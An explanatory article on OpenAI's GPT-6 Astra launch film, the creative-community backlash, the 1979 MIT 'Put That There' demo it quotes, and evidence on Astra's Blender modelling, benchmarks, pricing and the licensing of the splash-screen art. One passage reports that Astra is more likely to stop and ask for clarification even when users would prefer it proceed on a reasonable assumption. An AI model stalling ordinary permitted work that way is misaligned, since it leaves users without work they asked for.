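# OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra advert and the dispute over creative work

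## What the advert shows and who objected

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, an artificial intelligence model, on 3 September 2026 with a promotional film in which people speak to a large screen and the model does what they ask. It draws a rocket, rebuilds it in 3D, turns it into a game and orders food in the meantime. The model does the 3D work in Blender, a free program that many independent artists use. A Blender user complained about this on X on the day of the launch. The next day an artist complained that her picture was in the film, and on 6 September the design magazine Creative Bloq published an article describing "an inescapable bleakness" in the future the film depicts.

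The written record of the dispute is small, consisting of one critical article in the design press, a few posts, a parody and some trade coverage. Much of what people published about the film in its first week praised it.

### The model and the program

OpenAI sells Astra as an agent. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and waits for the next one, an agent uses software and websites to carry out a task of many steps by itself. In its announcement, *Introducing GPT-6-Astra*, the company promised, "Anything you can do on a computer, Astra can do for you."

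That promise relies on computer use, the model's ability to operate ordinary programs through the screen, mouse and keyboard, or through commands sent to the program. Typically, the model looks at an image of the screen, chooses an action such as a click, performs it and looks again. One task can take hundreds of these rounds, according to 爱范儿's *GPT-6 Astra 正式发布* (2026), a launch report from a Chinese technology site. Franzen (2026) explained in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, an article for the news site VentureBeat, that companies used to need a purpose-built connection between an AI system and each program it worked with. A model that can use the same windows and menus as a person needs no such connection, so it can use Blender without anyone at Blender having to do anything.

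OpenAI called the model the most intelligent in the world and the most "aligned", meaning that it acts as people intend, on its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". OpenAI's charter, as quoted by Franzen, defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Artists who followed the launch news saw the film alongside the claim that this era had begun.

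Blender is free, open-source software for 3D modelling and animation. Users build an object as a 3D shape, which the program can rotate, light, animate or export to a game or a printer. Donations support its development, and its licence lets anyone use, study, change and share it for any purpose. Every release has a splash screen, a picture by an artist that the program shows while it starts. The splash screen for Blender 5.2 shows a puma.

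### What happens in the film

The film opens with archive footage of a room that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built in 1979, in which a person could give spoken orders to a wall-sized screen. Somebody asks the computer for a yellow circle, and the computer draws one. MIT Media Lab's *In 1979, Researchers Here Said "Put That There"* confirms that OpenAI used this recording.

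The film then cuts to the present, where the speaker builds on the yellow circle with a longer series of requests. techAU's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra offers parallel agent workflows, background computer use* (2026) gives the fullest account of the steps. The speaker tells Astra to turn the circle into the window of a rocket ship, then to add more detail, make the drawing into a 3D model in Blender, and produce an STL file, a common format for 3D printers. According to The Blaze's *OpenAI's newest model is all techies want* (2026), the speaker is a man who goes through several versions of the drawing before moving on to Blender. In his Creative Bloq article, Joe Foley mentions printing the rocket as a souvenir for the living room. The descriptions don't make clear whether a finished print appears on camera.

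The rocket also appears in a video game. This is probably the game techAU describes, in which the player dodges asteroids with the arrow keys, though techAU mixes scenes from the film with other demonstrations. During the game, Astra orders a meal of beef and rice. Foley calls the meal dinner, while *OpenAI Agrees* (2026), a blog post by the remote-work software company Roam, calls it lunch.

The advert also shows other people giving Astra tasks. A woman asks it to find a particular image in her computer's downloads folder and add it to an eBay listing. The person who books a tennis court is apparently a fashion designer, since Foley wonders whether the designer has any friends to play with. 爱范儿 mentions people who eat with chopsticks or swing a racket while they give their orders.

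It is less clear whether the film shows a legal contract. Axios, in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported on a video demonstration in which Astra formatted a contract and built a 3D game while it searched for food and booked a tennis court. The report does not identify the video, but those tasks match the film so closely that Axios was very likely describing it. Franzen also mentions a legal agreement, but lists it among other things OpenAI demonstrated, separately from the film.

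The people in these scenes stand or sit in front of a projected image and talk, without having to touch a computer, and the finished work appears after a short wait. Roam's writer took the setting for a living room or a home office. Several people appear in the film, but Foley saw one person alone in a room and based an objection on that.

Little is public about how OpenAI made the film. The company's announcement credits the archive clip to the MIT Media Laboratory, Chris Schmandt and Eric Hulteen. Neither the announcement nor the press accounts name a director, production company or advertising agency, and the press accounts give no running time. Franzen identifies the people on screen as OpenAI employees, whereas The Blaze refers to them only as a cast. If Franzen is right, an employee presumably plays the fashion designer. The Blaze also points out that the film was clearly a recording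 and not a live demonstration, so it is weak evidence of how the model performs in ordinary use.

OpenAI released the film online. GeenStijl's *OpenAI lanceert GPT-6 Astra*, a Dutch blog post from the morning after the launch, embeds a YouTube copy and links to OpenAI's post on X. Trade magazines call the film a commercial, but it is not established whether OpenAI also paid to show it on television or elsewhere. The film had about 133 million views by 8 September, according to Roam. Roam does not explain how it arrived at the figure, and a view on social media may last only a second or two.

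### From the launch to the Creative Bloq article

The mockery of Astra's promotion before the launch was unrelated to art. The Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi reported that users on X made fun of OpenAI's space-themed teasers because ChatGPT was failing at the time.

On 3 September, the day of the launch, people with early access began posting their own experiments. NDTV Profit's *'3D Designer At Fingertips'* collected several of these posts. Tom Krcha had given Astra a picture of a house and got back a 3D model with furniture, appliances and toys. "Everyone in the world now has a 3D designer at their fingertips," he wrote approvingly. Another user wrote that Astra was doing all the architect's work, from the design to the walkthrough.

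The earliest complaint that Foley reproduces, from the same day, came from a Blender user who was furious to see the program in an advert for ChatGPT. Blender is free and do-it-yourself, with a large community happy to teach newcomers. The user was also angry at Blender, as if the project had agreed to appear, though Foley's article contains no sign that it had.

On 4 September the artist who made the puma picture wrote that she was disgusted to see her work in an OpenAI advert. The picture presumably appears in the advert because Blender displays it at startup.

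The GeenStijl writer, who uses the name Spartacus and is from outside the art world, also objected that morning. The writer thought the film showed the human disappearing from "human" creation, and asked whether a person is still creating if creating comes down to asking a computer to create something. The GeenStijl post also mentions an unusual number of likes and awestruck comments on X. This suggests that the objectors were a minority among the people who reacted there, though likes on OpenAI's own post are a poor guide to opinion among artists.

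A post on 5 September raised a different worry. Its author expected that anyone would soon be able to give an AI system a video clip or screenshot of a game and get a nearly identical copy to play or sell. The post does not mention the film.

Foley's article appeared on 6 September in Creative Bloq, which covers art, design and technology for people who work in those fields. Foley is a regular freelance journalist and editor there. He is also a project manager at a design and production agency, where he runs a team of designers, photographers and video editors, so he knows first-hand the kind of work the film depicts.

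Much of the article is an ordinary product report. Foley repeats OpenAI's description of the model and mentions Playco, a games start-up that, according to OpenAI, used Astra to halve the manual fixes in its prototyping. He describes another demonstration in which Astra models a house in Blender and turns it into a scene that a client can walk through. He acknowledges that some people expect faster and more accessible 3D work, and he reports doubts about the model's cost and how it compares with rivals. He is also sceptical of OpenAI's decision to delay the release, which he treats as a familiar way to market new models.

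There is little evidence of how the film was received. Foley writes that many Blender users "aren't thrilled", and he may well be right, but he gives no count and cites only two posts, one by a user and one by the artist. *How Goodwipes Spoofed Astra and AI, Butt Good*, a later article in the advertising magazine Muse by Clios about a wet-wipe maker's parody, described the film as "derided". It gave no examples, so the description is only an impression of the film's reputation and doesn't corroborate Foley's "many".

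### The objections and the missing replies

The complaints overlap, but they can be separated roughly as follows:

- The artist objects that her picture appears in an advertisement for OpenAI.
- Blender users object that OpenAI is promoting its product with a program that belongs, in spirit if not in law, to a community that makes things itself.
- Foley reports the further grievance that the film uses this program to suggest that independent artists are superfluous.
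- GeenStijl's writer doubts that asking a machine for a thing counts as making it.
- Foley finds the film bleak because it shows creative work as one person talking to a screen, with the remaining reasons to deal with other people gone.
- The author of the post about games fears cheap copies of other people's work.

OpenAI, the Blender Foundation (the non-profit behind the program) and whoever made the film do not appear to have answered any of these complaints publicly, though the press could easily have missed a short reply in a thread on X. Foley does not quote any of them or mention asking them for comment. The MIT Media Lab responded warmly to the film, but it was writing about the use of its own footage.

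Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised on 4 September for Astra's rollout, not for the advert. OpenAI had released the model the day before to a limited set of organisations through Daybreak, its restricted-access programme, and had promised it to paying ChatGPT users and developers "over the coming days". Most paying subscribers therefore could not open Astra on launch day, according to *OpenAI Launched GPT-6 Astra to Headlines, Not to Paying Users* (2026), an article on The AI Downside, a site that collects criticisms of AI. Altman called the rollout "messy", and OpenAI reset subscribers' usage limits once for each day they waited.

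Most people who watched the film in its first days could not check it against the model. That probably includes the Blender user and the artist, whose posts were about what the film showed and did not depend on whether Astra worked as shown. It also includes most of the admirers. The exceptions were people such as Krcha, who had early access and could post their own results.

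## The 1979 MIT experiment the film quotes

The yellow circle at the start of the film comes from "Put That There", a demonstration that Richard Bolt, Chris Schmandt and Eric Hulteen made at MIT's Architecture Machine Group, a forerunner of the MIT Media Lab. A person could point at a shape on a large screen, then say "put that there" while pointing somewhere else, and the shape would move to the new spot. OpenAI's film presents Astra as the continuation of this work, which it is in the sense that both systems respond to spoken requests. But the person in the MIT demonstration decided what went where, while the man with the rocket leaves most of the drawing to the model.

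### How the system worked

*Put-That-There* (Bolt, 1980) describes the equipment and the commands in detail. The demonstration took place in the Media Room, a space about the size of a personal office. The user sat in an armchair about eight feet from a frosted-glass screen that covered a wall, and a projector in the next room cast the picture onto it from behind. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, paid for the work.

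The researchers combined two commercial devices. One was a speech recogniser from the Japanese company NEC, which compared the sound from a headset microphone with stored patterns. The user first had to train it by saying each word, usually once. It could store 120 words and recognise up to five of them in a sentence spoken without pauses, whereas users of simpler machines had to speak one clipped word at a time.

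The other device, from a company called Polhemus, tracked the user's arm. A plastic cube less than an inch across sat on a watchband at the wrist, and a larger cube on a pedestal beside the chair gave off a magnetic field. Each cube contained three coils at right angles to one another. The system compared the signals in the small cube's coils to determine which way it was facing, and could estimate its distance from how much the signal had weakened. From these it calculated where on the screen the arm was pointing and marked the spot with a small white "x" that moved with the arm.

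In the clip that OpenAI used, a man with his hand raised says "create a yellow circle... there", according to Xataka's *Del vibe coding al "vibe doing"*, an article on a Spanish technology site. The pause before the last word is part of how the system worked. Bolt went through an almost identical command, for a blue square, and the yellow circle would have gone like this:

1. The user points at the screen and the white "x" follows.
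2. The user says "create a yellow circle". The recogniser turns the words into codes and sends them to the main computer, where "create" starts a routine that needs a shape, a colour, a size and a place.
3. The user has given the shape and the colour. Nobody has mentioned size, so the routine uses its default, medium.
4. The routine still lacks a place, so it waits. The user can take some time to move the "x" around.
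5. The user says "there". The computer reads the position of the "x" at that moment and draws the circle on the spot.

The computer therefore checked where the arm was pointing when the user said "there". Bolt called the word a "voice button", and it did roughly what a mouse click does now. The whole command was five words long, the most the recogniser could accept.

"Put that there" needed two such readings. When the user said "that", the computer noted which shape lay under the "x", and at "there" it noted where the shape should go. A selected shape's colour faded for a moment to show the user that the system had found it. The user didn't need to know what the shape was called, and Bolt compared this with teaching a small child the word "cat" by pointing at one. He thought speech and gesture each made up for a weakness in the other. A spoken "there" has no meaning unless the user points,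 and pointing alone doesn't show whether to move a shape or delete it.

### What it could not do

The system offered basic shapes such as circles, squares and diamonds, in three sizes and a fixed set of colours. The shapes did not represent anything. The system could not have drawn a rocket, though a patient user could perhaps have assembled something like one from these shapes. Users could name a shape, such as a blue square, by saying "call that... the calendar", but the name was only a label. Bolt imagined that somebody might later build an appointment book behind the blue square.

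It was also poor at vague instructions. A user could ask for a triangle "to the right of the green square", but the programmers had chosen the distance in advance. Bolt admitted that the meaning of such phrases was complex and said the user could adjust the position afterwards.

Schmandt and Hulteen (1982), in *The Intelligent Voice-Interactive Interface*, wrote that speech recognisers were far from fully accurate, whatever the manufacturers claimed, and that the hardware would never come close to matching the human ear. They designed a later version of "Put That There" to cope with recognition errors. The user moved ships around a map of the Caribbean, and the computer could answer in a synthetic voice. If the user asked to move a tanker and the map held several, the computer asked "which one". If it recognised only the word "move", it first checked whether the user was pointing at something,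 and asked "what object" if that didn't help.

This later version could also interpret some incomplete commands. If the recogniser picked up only "blue oil tanker" and the map had no such ship, the program treated this as a request for a new one. If the map already had one, the program asked the user what to do with it.

### Directing and delegating

"Put That There" was almost entirely a system for directing a machine, with the user choosing each object and place and the machine carrying out those choices, rather than for delegating to it by naming a result and letting it make the choices along the way. The choices the system did make, such as the default size, were small, and programmers had fixed them beforehand, so a user could soon learn what to expect.

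The film cuts directly from the first kind of request to the second. The table lists the requests in the order they appear in techAU's account of the rocket scene. The last column is inferred from what each request leaves open, because the published accounts paraphrase the speaker and may omit some of his instructions.

| Request | What the speaker decides | What the model probably decides |
|---|---|---|
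| Turn the circle into the window of a rocket ship | The subject, and the circle's part in it | The rocket's outline, proportions and colours, and the style of the drawing |
| Make it more detailed | That the first drawing is too plain | Which details to add, and where |
| Make a 3D model in Blender | The program, and the change from a flat picture to a solid object | The depth of the object, its surfaces and the sides that the drawing doesn't show |
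| Produce an STL file | The file format | The size of the object and any changes that printing requires |
| Put the rocket in a game | That there should be a game with this rocket in it | The look and speed of the game, and perhaps its rules |

The speaker decides what to make and when to stop, while the model determines nearly everything a viewer would see in the finished rocket. A client and an illustrator divide work in a similar way, though a client who cares about the result usually gives a fuller brief.

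The Blaze mentions several versions of the drawing, which gave the man a chance to reject what he didn't like. Choosing among versions is a real creative decision, but how much control it gave him depends on what he said between them. "Make the fins shorter" would be directing in the 1979 sense, whereas "make it more detailed" leaves the choice of details open. The accounts include only the second kind of remark.

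Xataka describes the change in similar terms. Its writer argues that using a computer has until now meant knowing how to get something done, whereas with Astra the person supplies the "what" and the machine works out the "how". The writer's example is a request for a report on the year's travel spending, where the "how" means finding the data, opening the right programs and pressing the right buttons. The person loses very little by delegating these steps, because the total should be the same whichever buttons the machine presses. A drawing of a rocket has no single correct result, and deciding how to draw it largely means deciding what it looks like, so a person who delegates the drawing also gives up part of the design.

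The disagreement between admirers and critics of the film depends partly on this. The techAU writer says that the "sheer friction of execution", rather than the idea, has always been the bottleneck for people who make things, and praises Astra for filling in the "visual blanks" of a vague vision. That is a fair description of the benefit to somebody who wants a rocket to print, but filling in those blanks is a large part of the work for somebody who draws rockets. VICE's *GPT-6 Astra Can Build Video Games Fast, but They Look Awfully Familiar* takes a position between these two. Its writer is scornful of the model's games, yet argues that a playable game still needs ideas, taste, experiment and repeated revision, even when a computer can move objects around in Blender without constant orders. On that view, a person who delegates the execution still has plenty to decide, if he or she wants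 to.

Axios reported that Amelia Glaese, a research vice-president at OpenAI, told reporters the company had taken care to teach Astra to stay within what the user intended. This is OpenAI's answer to the risks of delegating, and it matters a great deal when an agent can spend money or delete files. It helps less with the rocket, because a speaker who asks only for more detail may have no intention about the fins, so the model can make most of the choices and still stay within his wishes.

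### Two readings of the same clip

In a favourable post about the film, the MIT Media Lab described the premise of the 1979 experiment as "machines should adapt to human language, not the other way around". It said Astra works toward that premise by understanding intent, resolving ambiguity and acting for the user, on a scale the inventors could only have imagined. The Media Lab has an obvious interest in this reading because it grew out of the Architecture Machine Group and other groups in 1985.

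The early papers support a good part of it. Schmandt and Hulteen wanted a simple, conversational way to use sophisticated computers, and they wrote that the system's intelligence should go toward understanding the user's task as well as the user's words. The blue tanker shows that they were willing to let a program act on a guess. Schmandt kept working in this direction. In a later chapter on voice communication, he explained that terse commands and replies were far more common than conversation because of the technology's limits at the time, which suggests that he didn't regard short orders as the ideal. Schmandt, Arons and Simmons also built the Conversational Desktop, an office system designed to resolve unclear requests through dialogue, which they described in *Voice Interaction in an Integrated Office and Telecommunications Environment* (1985).

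In the MIT experiment, the user did what the Media Lab called "resolving ambiguity", by pointing or by answering a question. The practical uses Bolt suggested also left the choices to the user. He imagined people moving ships around a harbour map, or trying out rooms "here" and "there" on a floor plan. In the rocket scene, the model seems to resolve the ambiguity itself by picking something, since the published accounts don't mention Astra asking the man anything.

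The film also appears to leave out the pointing, since the people in it only speak. Bolt had stressed that some places are hard to describe in words, for instance when there is nothing nearby to refer to, and that pointing solves the problem at once. Schmandt and Hulteen went further, arguing that people should be able to give any command through any channel, including speech, gesture, touch and eye movement. A person who can only talk has to describe a position or let the machine choose one, which pushes them toward delegating. This applies to the film more than to the product, because Astra users can still use a mouse and keyboard, as Xataka notes.

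In Creative Bloq, Joe Foley also recognised the homage and called the MIT project pioneering, but he objected to the solitary future he thought the film had turned it into. The original demonstration, too, had one user in a chair facing a screen. But Bolt was testing a way of giving commands and made no claim about how people would spend their working days, whereas OpenAI's film shows the same arrangement in scenes of work, meals and leisure. Foley's reading is therefore compatible with the Media Lab's. The Media Lab has the better evidence for judging the film as a step in the design of computers, but Foley judges it as a picture of how people might live, and the 1979 experiment offers little guidance on that.

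None of the three researchers appears to have commented publicly on the film, and the Media Lab's post quotes none of them. Xataka's writer wished he knew what Schmandt thought and guessed that Schmandt would find it wonderful. The credit for the clip in *Introducing GPT-6-Astra* suggests that the Media Lab, Schmandt and Hulteen supplied the footage or agreed to its use, but people can allow the use of old footage without endorsing the product it advertises.

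The credit omits Bolt, the sole author of the 1980 paper. This may reflect who held or provided the recording. Bolt thanked Schmandt and Hulteen for the programming and systems expertise behind the demonstration, and two years later they thanked him for the insight behind its concept.

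## Can the model do what the film shows?

Astra can largely do what the film shows, though not as quickly and rarely from such short prompts. Within days of the launch, people outside OpenAI had used it to build objects in Blender, and at least one had turned the result into a scene that visitors could walk through. Astra's ability matters more to some objections than to others. The artist behind the puma would have the same complaint however capable the model was, but the fear that it will take artists' work depends on how good its own work is.

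### From a drawing to a playable scene

To build the film's rocket in 3D, the model has to guess its depth and hidden sides, then describe the whole object in instructions that Blender can carry out. It can do this by clicking through Blender's menus or by writing a script in the programming language Python. Blender's Python interface lets a script do most of what a user can.

In *The next generation in intelligence for work*, a post for business customers, OpenAI stressed that Astra can work in applications that have no such interface. The Blender demonstrations relied less on that ability than the film might suggest. *Architectural visualization with Astra* (Ricouard, 2026), written by an OpenAI engineer, gives the most detailed account of one. In that project, Astra built the scene with Python scripts and did some of the work with Blender in background mode, which opens no window. It also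 opened the scene on the screen to inspect it.

For the film's rocket, the procedure would go roughly like this. The model identifies the parts in the drawing, say a tube, a cone, fins and a round window. It writes a script that creates each part at a set size and position, gives it a colour and a material, and adds lights and a camera. Blender runs the script and renders a still preview from the camera's viewpoint. The model checks the preview for errors, rewrites the lines that caused them and renders again.

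Much of the quality comes from this checking. When Ricouard was designing a house, Astra corrected a throw on the sofa and plants that cut into other objects before he saw the first version. Later, a flat part of a steel sink looked pinched because of a fault in the sink's surface normals, the directions that determine how light shades a surface, and Astra fixed them. In a solar system project, Astra detected that the edge of the picture cut off Saturn's rings, so it widened the view.

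To turn a Blender scene into a game, the model has to move it into a game engine, the program that redraws the scene many times a second as the player moves. Ricouard used Unreal Engine 5. Astra exported the shapes as FBX files, a common exchange format, with a list of each part's position and material. It converted Blender's metres into Unreal's centimetres and rebuilt the materials, some only approximately. Then it added a character who could walk, floors to hold the character up and walls to stop it.

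The closest documented parallel to the film's rocket is a spaceship in OpenAI's *Building games with Astra* (2026). The developer disliked the wings on an early version and asked for pictures of the ship from several angles, which also removed much of the guesswork about its hidden sides. Astra built a new ship in Blender from the picture the developer chose, and the Blender file has 193 separate parts that a person can edit. Astra also exported a lighter version with 14,968 triangles, because game engines draw surfaces as triangles and have less work to do when there are fewer of them.

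A 3D print doesn't need any of the game machinery, because an STL file contains only the object's surface. But that surface has to be closed and the walls have to be thick enough to print, and a rocket that meets neither requirement can still look perfect in a rendered picture.

### OpenAI's demonstrations

Ricouard's house, the demonstration Joe Foley described in Creative Bloq, is OpenAI's best evidence that the film depicts a real ability. The first version came from a single short prompt for a beautiful house with minimalist furniture, a nice garden and cinematic light. It had one furnished living area, but the private rooms were only an outer shell.

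The complete house took many more requests. Ricouard asked for a forest and a low sun, then for a floor plan, which he approved before Astra modelled any of the new rooms. He then asked for furniture, warmer lighting and small details that made the house look lived in, such as a mug and a set of keys. He also reviewed previews of a 30-second camera tour and had Astra adjust the framing before it rendered the 900 final frames. He doesn't say how many requests he made or how long the work took.

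Astra did not make the forest's trees, ferns and rocks or the scanned textures of oak, walnut and plaster, which came from Poly Haven, a library of free 3D assets. Ricouard also acknowledges that the bathroom mirrors in the Unreal version still show faulty reflections, and that a professional would have to review the plan before anybody built from it. He writes that he "kept deciding what kind of place I wanted to build" while Astra carried out the work, so he had much more to do than the man in the film.

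The spaceship is part of a game with 2,048 star systems, where the player can fly from open space down to a planet's surface. Astra tested parts of the game without help. It loaded prepared scenes such as an orbit or a landing, captured screenshots and read the game's internal data. Separate tests used the real controls to fly the ship. The developer still had to play the game and report what felt wrong, such as a planet almost vanishing on approach while its terrain loaded. The film's game, if it is the asteroid one, is far simpler and well within what Astra can build.

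OpenAI's other examples suggest that the model can also work in programs other than Blender. According to Axios, they include a circuit board laid out in KiCad, a city scene in the game engine Unity and an animated car transmission made with FreeCAD and Blender.

Creative Bloq repeated OpenAI's claim that the start-up Playco halved the manual fixes to its prototypes, but this is weaker evidence. Playco presumably did the counting, and OpenAI published the result. Neither company appears to have said how many prototypes the figure covers, what counted as a fix, or whether the comparison was with an older model or with people working unaided. If the figure is right, somebody at Playco still had to make the other half of the fixes. The figure also covers only prototypes, which studios build to test whether an idea is worth pursuing, so we can infer little from it about finished games.

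### What the benchmarks measure

OpenAI's launch page gives scores on several standard tests of computer use and on BenchCAD. Neural4D's *GPT-6 Astra 3D modeling in Blender* describes BenchCAD as a test that involves reconstructing 3D shapes with the code used in computer-aided design. GPT-5.6 Sol was OpenAI's previous leading model, and the Claude models come from its rival Anthropic.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Best Claude score listed |
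|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 | Carry out tasks by operating a computer, with credit for partial success | 72.6% | 65.7% | 70.2% |
| ScreenSpot-Pro | Find the right button or icon in a screenshot of professional software | 92.7% | 76.9% | 87.3% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Complete professional assignments that take several steps | 59.3% | 53.6% | 55.5% |
| AutomationBench | Carry out computer workflows from various professions | 41.4% | 18.1% | 31.4% |
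| BenchCAD | Reconstruct 3D shapes with design code | 95.9% | 83.3% | 84.3% |

OpenAI ran its own models and reported the best score each one reached at any setting. Its comparisons with Claude are less exact because Claude's BenchCAD scores reflect three changes to the test. The launch page's table also has no OSWorld score for Claude Fable 5.1, the newest Claude model listed.

ScreenSpot-Pro and BenchCAD are the most relevant to the rocket. ScreenSpot-Pro tests whether a model can find a button on a screen, which it must do before it can click it. BenchCAD tests whether a model can reproduce a given shape, and one that can't is unlikely to be able to build a shape from a sketch. Astra does very well on both. However, BenchCAD doesn't measure whether the rocket is a good design. On OpenAI's internal set of design tasks, Astra scored 50.0% against 47.4% for its predecessor, a much smaller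 gain than in shape reconstruction.

The scores on longer work are lower. Astra missed more than a quarter of the available credit on OSWorld and well over half on AutomationBench. It was also slow compared with the film. OpenAI estimated from simulations that an OSWorld task took Astra roughly 40 minutes, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company's slogan about doing anything you can do on a computer ended with "Fast", which is fair as a comparison with the older model.

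### What other users made

一水 (2026) collected early testers' results for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI in *首批GPT-6内测结果好离谱啊*. The developer Pietro Schirano had Astra model an iPod in Blender and turn it into a working Mac application for browsing his coding sessions, all in 15 minutes. In another test, Claude Fable 5.1 built little more than the basic structure of a seaside villa, while Astra, given the same request, added folds in the sofa, cups on the table and plants in the distance. A third tester gave Astra a link to a property listing and got back a model of the house with a promotional video, but admitted that some details were inaccurate.

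*Exploring GPT-6 Astra's 3D Modeling*, an essay on the site yage.ai, describes a more sober trial. Its writer asked Astra to model the Hakurei Shrine, a building from the Japanese game series Touhou Project, and supplied no pictures. Astra researched the shrine online and delivered a model and a render after about half an hour. The trees were visibly crude, but the writer found the layout and atmosphere faithful to the original. Astra then moved the shrine into a web page where visitors can walk around it but not through its walls, although it passed some of the coding to Grok, a model from another company.

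This trial comes closest to the sequence in the film. The writer dictated the first request in a restaurant, and Astra understood it despite several transcription errors, so the film's spoken commands are realistic enough.

Other users reported similarly short sessions. Duncan Trussell's Blender scene reportedly took about 30 minutes and about five prompts. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes a widely read blog, got a detailed seaside scene of a pelican on a bicycle from three prompts, two of which basically asked for more flair and then for something "a whole lot better". He doesn't say which model he used, so his example is better evidence of how easily a coding agent can work with Blender than of what Astra can do. He only had to install Blender and tell the agent where it was.

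All of these results warrant some caution, because people with early access had every reason to show their best work and people rarely post their failed attempts on X. But the results come from different people with different requests, so OpenAI can't simply have prepared them in advance. MindStudio, a company that blogs about AI tools, says that testers with very different projects found Astra faithful to the style each of them wanted. VICE's writer thought its games looked familiar. Both may be right, because a model that closely follows a request for a clone of a well-known game will produce something familiar.

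### Would the models satisfy a professional?

A 3D artist would check the mesh as well as the rendered picture. The mesh is the net of small flat faces that forms an object's surface, and the arrangement of those faces is called topology. Artists usually prefer four-sided faces in orderly rows, particularly around elbows, knees and mouths, because badly placed faces make the surface crease or collapse when a character moves. Messy topology also makes an object tedious to change later.

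Independent professional judgments on this point are hard to find. Neural4D argues that Astra's house is valuable because it is a native Blender scene, which an artist can keep editing. Ricouard's account supports this. He shows the house without its textures, so viewers can inspect the walls, openings and furniture directly. But a scene can have hundreds of editable parts that each have poor topology.

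The most critical verdict from a 3D creator comes from a press release by Tripo AI, which sells a rival way of generating 3D models. *The Road Ahead* (2026) describes a creator called Stefan who first had Astra make models directly, but found the quality below his expectations and switched to Tripo's generator. The release also mentions a user who made a World of Warcraft fan game in 90 minutes with three prompts, also using Tripo's software. Tripo is unlikely to publicise an artist who found Astra good enough by itself. Still, its argument that animation requires better topology than a still picture is sound.

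The yage.ai essay, whose writer had no product to sell, reports the same weakness. The writer thought Astra was strongest at buildings and environments, while its characters strayed from the original designs and took "an exhausting amount of manual micro-management" to get right. The writer did get Astra to build the cartoon character Psyduck, give it a skeleton and make it copy a person's movements on a webcam. The result lacked the polish of an experienced team's work, but the writer estimated that it took a tenth or even a hundredth of the time and money.

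The rocket is therefore an easy subject. It is rigid and roughly symmetrical, and viewers have no particular original to compare it with. Modelling and animating a person would have been a harder test, and when Astra launched, the results would probably have needed much more work from the man instructing it.

### What the film compresses

Nobody appears to have published a full repeat of the film's sequence, from a yellow circle to a printable rocket and a game, with the times and all the requests included. But users have confirmed the modelling in Blender and the move to an interactive scene, and the spaceship shows that a picture can become an object in a game. Blender routinely exports STL files for 3D printing, but none of these accounts includes a printed rocket.

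The film probably differs most from ordinary use in how long the work takes. It shows finished work after a short wait, whereas the iPod took 15 minutes and the shrine about 30. OpenAI says on the launch page that its computer-use demonstration clips are edited excerpts. It doesn't seem to have said the same about the film, but a film that shows so many tasks must have cut most of the waiting.

Ordering dinner in the meantime is plausible too. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, says the model can keep reasoning while another program finishes a job and can divide work among subagents, which are copies of itself that run in parallel. According to techAU, a user can also change the instructions mid-task without starting again.

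Less obviously, the film also leaves out interruptions. According to the developer guide, Astra is more likely than earlier models to stop and ask for clarification, sometimes when the user would rather it made a reasonable assumption. OpenAI's products can also require approval before actions with real consequences, which may well include paying for a meal. So in ordinary use, the man might have had to answer a question about the rocket or confirm his order. That would give him slightly more control than he seems to have in the film, but showing it would make the film slightly less effective at advertising Astra's speed.

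### Price and later models

Developers pay for Astra by the token, a unit of text that is often part of a word. *Introducing GPT-6-Astra* lists prices per million tokens of $10 for new material the model reads, $1 for stored material it rereads, and $50 for what it writes. A modelling session in which Astra read a million new tokens and wrote 100,000 would cost $15. A fast mode costs twice as much and works up to twice as quickly. ChatGPT subscribers can use the model within their normal allowance.

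None of the users' trials includes a cost, so the price of producing a finished Blender model is unknown. It presumably rises with each round of checking and correction. Foley reported a worry that the cost of large requests would limit adoption. OpenAI replied, in effect, that Astra needs fewer tokens, and the developer guide estimates that it costs less per task than earlier models despite its higher price per token.

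Later releases have weakened the objection about cost. GPT-6.1 Sol offers nearly the same performance for less money, according to the developer guide, and GPT-6.1 Terra is a faster model suited to precise computer use. On 17 November 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra, with prices 20% lower for both reading and writing. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam at less than a third of the cost. GPT-6.2 Astra also beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points, although IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that Astra's score covered all 122 tasks and Fable's only 113.

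OpenAI also says that GPT-6.2 Astra writes software for games and 3D design that looks and works better. The announcement includes no separate score for work in Blender, so it is unclear whether the new model is better at characters or topology. However, the wait and the price were already falling less than three months after the film came out.

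## An artist's picture and a community's software in the film

The artist who objected to the film on 4 September is almost certainly Joanna Kobierska. Creative Bloq identified her only as the creator of the Blender 5.2 splash screen, but the Blender Foundation's release page, *Blender 5.2 LTS* (2026), and Thacker's CG Channel news story, *Blender 5.2 LTS is here* (2026), both credit Kobierska with that picture. The animal in it is a cave lion, an extinct big cat, according to 80 Level's *Blender 5.2 LTS Is Now In Beta*, though Creative Bloq called it a puma.

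Kobierska's single-sentence complaint is that her picture is in the film and that she finds it offensive for her work to help advertise OpenAI's product. Nobody appears to dispute that the picture is there, and what offends her is up to her. She did not accuse OpenAI of breaking the law, and she didn't mention credit or the training of AI models. People who side with her may be assuming more than she wrote, for instance that OpenAI took the picture unlawfully or trained Astra on it, and those claims need separate evidence.

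### Whether OpenAI needed permission

Blender's licence may already have given OpenAI permission to use the picture. Blender is released under the GNU General Public License (GPL), which requires people who redistribute a program to pass on the same freedoms they received. The Blender Foundation's licensing FAQ says the GPL also covers the splash screen. If that includes the cave lion picture, anyone can reproduce it, even to sell something, as long as they follow the licence.

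The GPL is awkward to follow for a picture because it was written for code. Anyone who distributes a changed version of a GPL program has to publish its source. The equivalent for a picture would presumably be the editable Blender scene, and on a very literal reading the same duty could extend to a film that contains the picture. The Foundation's answers avoid this result for screenshots. Whoever takes a screenshot can license it as they wish, so long as it illustrates how the software works, but individual items in it, such as icons, remain under the GPL. The Foundation had books and manuals in mind. A shot of Blender starting up might qualify even in an advert, but a close-up of the cave lion probably wouldn't.

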